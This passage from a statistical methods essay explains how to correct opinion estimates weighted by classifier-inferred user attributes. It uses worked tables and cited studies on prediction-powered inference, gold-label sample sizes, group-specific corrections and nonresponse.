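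With support coded as 1 and opposition as 0, only mislabelled supporters contribute. A young supporter labelled old counts 1.875 too much, and an old supporter labelled young counts 1.875 too little. The table shows the expected correction in the three variants, with numbers of people per 1,000 users:

| Old users labelled correctly | Estimate from labels | Young supporters labelled old | Old supporters labelled young | Correction | Corrected estimate |
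|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of supporters, 60% of opponents | 59.5% | 56 | 32 | −4.5 points | 55% |
| 30% of supporters, 80% of opponents | 55% | 56 | 56 | 0 | 55% |
| 90% of supporters, 40% of opponents | 64% | 56 | 8 | −9 points | 55% |

The correction gives the true figure in every row, whereas inversion with known error rates gave 55%, 46% and 64%.

These weights require the researcher to know that 20% of users are old. If the researcher assumed 25%, the corrected estimate would be 53.3%. The gold-standard sample can also supply this share. The simplest way is to compute the mean opinion of each true stratum in the sample and weight the means by population shares, then do the same with the labelled strata. The researcher then needs to know only the population shares.

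Users whom the classifier could not label can stay in the study. The researcher can, for example, give them a weight of 1 and use the gold-standard sample to correct any resulting bias, along with the bias from wrong labels.

### How many gold labels does it take?

The corrected estimate is right on average, but it can be too high or too low with any one gold-standard sample. If the study has so many labelled users that chance matters only in the gold-standard sample, then with the fixed weights above and 500 gold labels, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points in the first variant. An estimate from those 500 people alone has a standard error of 2.9 points. With 2,000 gold labels, the corrected estimate's standard error is about 1.2 points.

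Computing the stratum means within the sample does better, because it no longer matters if the sample happens to contain a few old people too many. The table compares starting points for the correction, again in the first variant:

| Starting estimate for all users | Before correction | Standard error, 500 gold labels | Standard error, 2,000 gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (gold-standard sample alone) | – | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
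| Raw mean, no classifier | 64% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Hard labels | 59.5% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Class probabilities | 61.75% | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Hard labels are no better here than no labels. Most of the gain comes from knowing the opinions of all users, which the raw mean already uses. A classifier has to be accurate to add much more. With a recall of 95% for both age groups, hard labels would reduce the standard error with 500 gold labels to 1.0 point.

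Before correction, class probabilities give estimates further from the truth than hard labels do, but after correction their estimates are more precise. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, found a similar pattern when language models classified texts. They asked three models for class probabilities on three datasets and used either these or the most probable category as the outcome in a regression. Without human labels, the probabilities gave smaller errors in five of nine comparisons. After a PPI-style correction, they gave smaller errors in all nine, by 3% to 21%. With DSL, which also learns from the human labels how to predict the outcome, the advantage was at most 4%.

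Kluger and colleagues also multiply both label-based estimates by a factor chosen to minimise the variance. In large samples, this guarantees the result is at least as precise as the gold-standard sample alone, however bad the labels are. For hard labels in the example, the best factor, about 0.77, reduces the standard error only from 1.8 to 1.7 points.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of gold labels needed by roughly their R², the squared correlation between predicted and true values. Its formulas can be used to calculate this from a classifier's recall for each group. The classifier in the example labels 84% of users correctly, but its R² for estimating the share of users who are old is 0.25, so it reduces the number of gold labels needed by only about a quarter.

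### An older idea, and a warning about groups

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that PPI for a mean is identical to the difference estimator, which survey statisticians published in 1976. This estimator averages the predictions for a whole population and adds the average prediction error in a random sample. The version of PPI with a multiplying factor also has an older equivalent, the generalised regression estimator.

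Mozer warns against using one pooled correction to compare groups. Suppose support is 55% among both English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users, but the labels give estimates of 59.5% and 64%. A gold-standard sample with equal numbers from each group gives an average correction of −6.75 points. Applying this to both groups leaves the false gap of 4.5 points. Removing the gap requires a separate correction for each group, not just more gold labels.

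This is a problem for small groups. If 3% of users write in some language, a random sample of 500 will contain about 15 of them. If the classifier makes the same errors on them as in the example, the standard error of their estimate will be about 10 points, more than twice the bias the correction is supposed to remove. The correction reduces the average squared error only when there are at least about 80 gold labels. With fewer, the researcher may do better to report the uncorrected figure with a sensitivity analysis, or no figure at all.

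The researcher can also take more gold labels from rare groups. Both DSL and the method of Kluger and colleagues allow this, provided that the researcher knows every user's probability of selection and none is zero. The standard rule in survey sampling is to make the number from each group proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the errors in it. True age is unknown before the survey, so the researcher has to select by label. The table shows four ways to divide 500 gold labels in the first variant, with hard labels as the starting point:

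| Users labelled young | Users labelled old | Old people in the sample | Standard error, overall support | Standard error, support among the old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 1.8 points | 4.5 points |
| 320 | 180 | 140 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 250 | 250 | 175 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 400 | 250 | 2.5 | 6.4 |

The first row matches the mix of labels on the platform. Moving some gold labels to users labelled old helps slightly, but moving too many does harm. The last row has the most old people but the least precise estimates, even of support among the old, because 40% of old users are labelled young and only 10 people in that sample represent them. Each of these 10 has to count 16 times as much as an old person labelled correctly. The best division depends on error rates that the researcher doesn't know in advance, so it makes sense to start with a small pilot sample.

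### Inferred groups in a regression

TeBlunthuis and colleagues, whose simulations showed how wrong labels can reverse the sign of an effect, also developed a correction for regressions. It fits three models together: one for how the outcome depends on the true group, one for how common each group is, and an error model for how the label depends on the true group, the outcome and the other variables. When a user's true group is unknown, it includes the user once in each possible group and weights each copy by its probability.

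In the first variant of the example, 46% of supporters labelled old are actually old, compared with 75% of opponents with that label. In the third variant, the figures are 56% and 67%. The method estimates these differences from the gold-standard sample, so it can account for errors that depend on opinion. With 500 gold labels, this kind of calculation would give the overall estimate in the first variant a standard error of 1.5 points, the same as the earlier table shows for class probabilities.

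TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared their method with three others in simulated datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 cases, 100 to 400 of which had human labels. When a classifier supplied a predictor and its errors were unrelated to the outcome, their method, multiple imputation (which fills in the missing true values several times) and a calibration method that assumes unrelated errors all recovered the true effect. When the errors depended on the outcome, only their method and multiple imputation recovered it, and multiple imputation was less precise. When the classifier supplied the outcome, only their method worked. The fourth method, which took its error rates from a confusion matrix as inversion does, was biased in every simulation.

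Using the human labels alone also gave the right answer on average every time, but with more random error. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to try using only human labels before using a classifier. They also recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected results.

Their method depends on a correct error model. If the classifier does worse on old people in rural areas and the model leaves this out, some bias can remain. Kluger and colleagues' correction needs no such model. They tested it by regressing house prices on variables that included night-time light and road density, which a program had predicted from satellite images. Each of 10,000 simulations used 40,000 places, 1,500 of them with true values. Using the predictions alone consistently overstated the effect of night-time light. The corrected estimates were approximately unbiased and varied less than those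 from the 1,500 places alone.

Applying this correction to MRP would take care. The correction assumes that the label-based estimates from the gold-standard sample and from all users approach the same value as both samples grow. But MRP pulls estimates for small strata towards the average, and does so more strongly with 500 users than with 100,000. With a small gold-standard sample, the correction would partly reflect this difference in how strongly the estimates are pulled.

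*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that confidence intervals become too narrow when researchers use the same gold labels to train or improve a classifier and to correct its estimates, because the classifier's errors look smaller on cases it has already seen. The usual solution is to split the gold-standard sample into parts and label each part with a classifier trained on the others.

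### When the gold-standard sample is not random

The guarantees assume that the researcher obtains the true attributes of everyone selected. In practice the researcher has to ask people for their attributes, and many decline. Song and colleagues found that when the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, every method they tested was biased, including the one that used only the complete cases.

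The harm this does depends on who declines. If supporters in the first variant were twice as likely as opponents to answer the survey, the estimate of support from the gold-standard sample alone would be 69.7%. The corrected estimate would be 54.9%, which is almost exactly right, because the surplus of supporters raises both estimates in the bracket by nearly the same amount.

The correction works less well if the people the classifier mislabels are also less likely to answer the survey, as people who guard their privacy may be. A larger survey would not fix this. In the third variant, most of the old users labelled young oppose the policy. If these users are half as likely to answer as everyone else, the corrected estimate is 57.3% instead of 55%. If none of them answer, the estimate is 62%, and the correction removes only 2 of the 9 points of bias.

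The researcher can compare respondents with all users on anything visible for both, such as labels, posting habits and measured opinion, and weight the respondents to match. In the case where old users labelled young are half as likely to answer, weighting on label and opinion lowers the estimate only from 57.3% to 56.8%, because respondents and non-respondents with the same label and opinion still differ in age, which the researcher doesn't know for non-respondents.

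### When the labels are not self-reports

Crowd workers can label any user, so the labelled sample can be random. But the correction then moves the estimate towards what the researcher would get by weighting on perceived age. If the workers made the same mistakes as the classifier, the correction in the first variant would be zero, the estimate would stay at 59.5%, and the confidence interval would not account for the error. TeBlunthuis and colleagues likewise assume that human labels contain no errors, which is a strong assumption for age because crowd workers often get it wrong.

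In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026), a program scores every case, two people label a random subset, and an expert decides the correct label for a random part of that subset. The expert's decisions correct the human labels, which then correct the program's scores. In simulations with 50,000 cases, 10% of which had human labels, and in tests on Wikipedia comments, the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The errors were 10% to 17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone, as long as the ordinary human labels contained useful information.

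Crowd workers could label several thousand social media profiles, and a survey of some of those users could replace the expert. This would get more use out of a small number of self-reports. It would not solve nonresponse, because Chew and Williams assume that the researcher controls who receives the final label.

### Has anyone applied this to social media opinion?

No study appears to have used PPI, DSL or a similar correction on an opinion estimate weighted by inferred attributes. Cerina, whose PoSSUM polls are among the most developed examples of such weighting, treated GPT-4o's labels as correct.

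In a comparable study of local government, *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2026) used an AI model to classify speakers in recordings of US city council meetings as officials or members of the public. They compared the model's labels for 1,761 speakers with the majority label of three annotators, found an accuracy of 87.7%, and carried the remaining error through to their estimates of how long the public spoke. However, they used the labels to determine what to measure, not how much weight to give each person's opinion.

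Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, used PPI to add predictions to a survey. They predicted the answers to 83 questions from demographic data on more than three million Americans, then corrected the predictions with real survey answers. For averages, this improved precision as much as adding about 7% to 12% more respondents when the predictions came from models trained on survey data, and less than 3% when they came from language models. The gains were small because demographics predict most opinions poorly. Wei and Zhu also warn that PPI doesn't correct for nonresponse or coverage gaps in the survey itself.

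Social media researchers have an advantage in that they can use a program to measure an opinion for every user who posts about a topic. But the program also makes errors, and a gold-standard sample that contains only ages and genders can't correct them. If the survey also asks for the opinion, the same formula can correct both these errors and those in the inferred attributes. The survey answers then replace the program's output in the estimate from true attributes. Neither version corrects for self-selection within strata.

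Cost may be one reason why nobody has tried this. Starting from hard labels, the first variant needs about 1,560 gold labels for a margin of error of 2 points. At the rates of X use and handle sharing assumed earlier, a researcher would have to survey about 21,000 adults to get them. Asking those 21,000 people about the policy directly would give a margin of error below 1 point, without any posts.

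A gold-standard sample is therefore most useful when one survey can correct many estimates. Birth years don't change and people's gender rarely does, so the same answers could correct estimates on other topics or for dates before the survey. Each estimate would still need enough respondents who had posted about its topic, and they would have to resemble the other users who posted about it.
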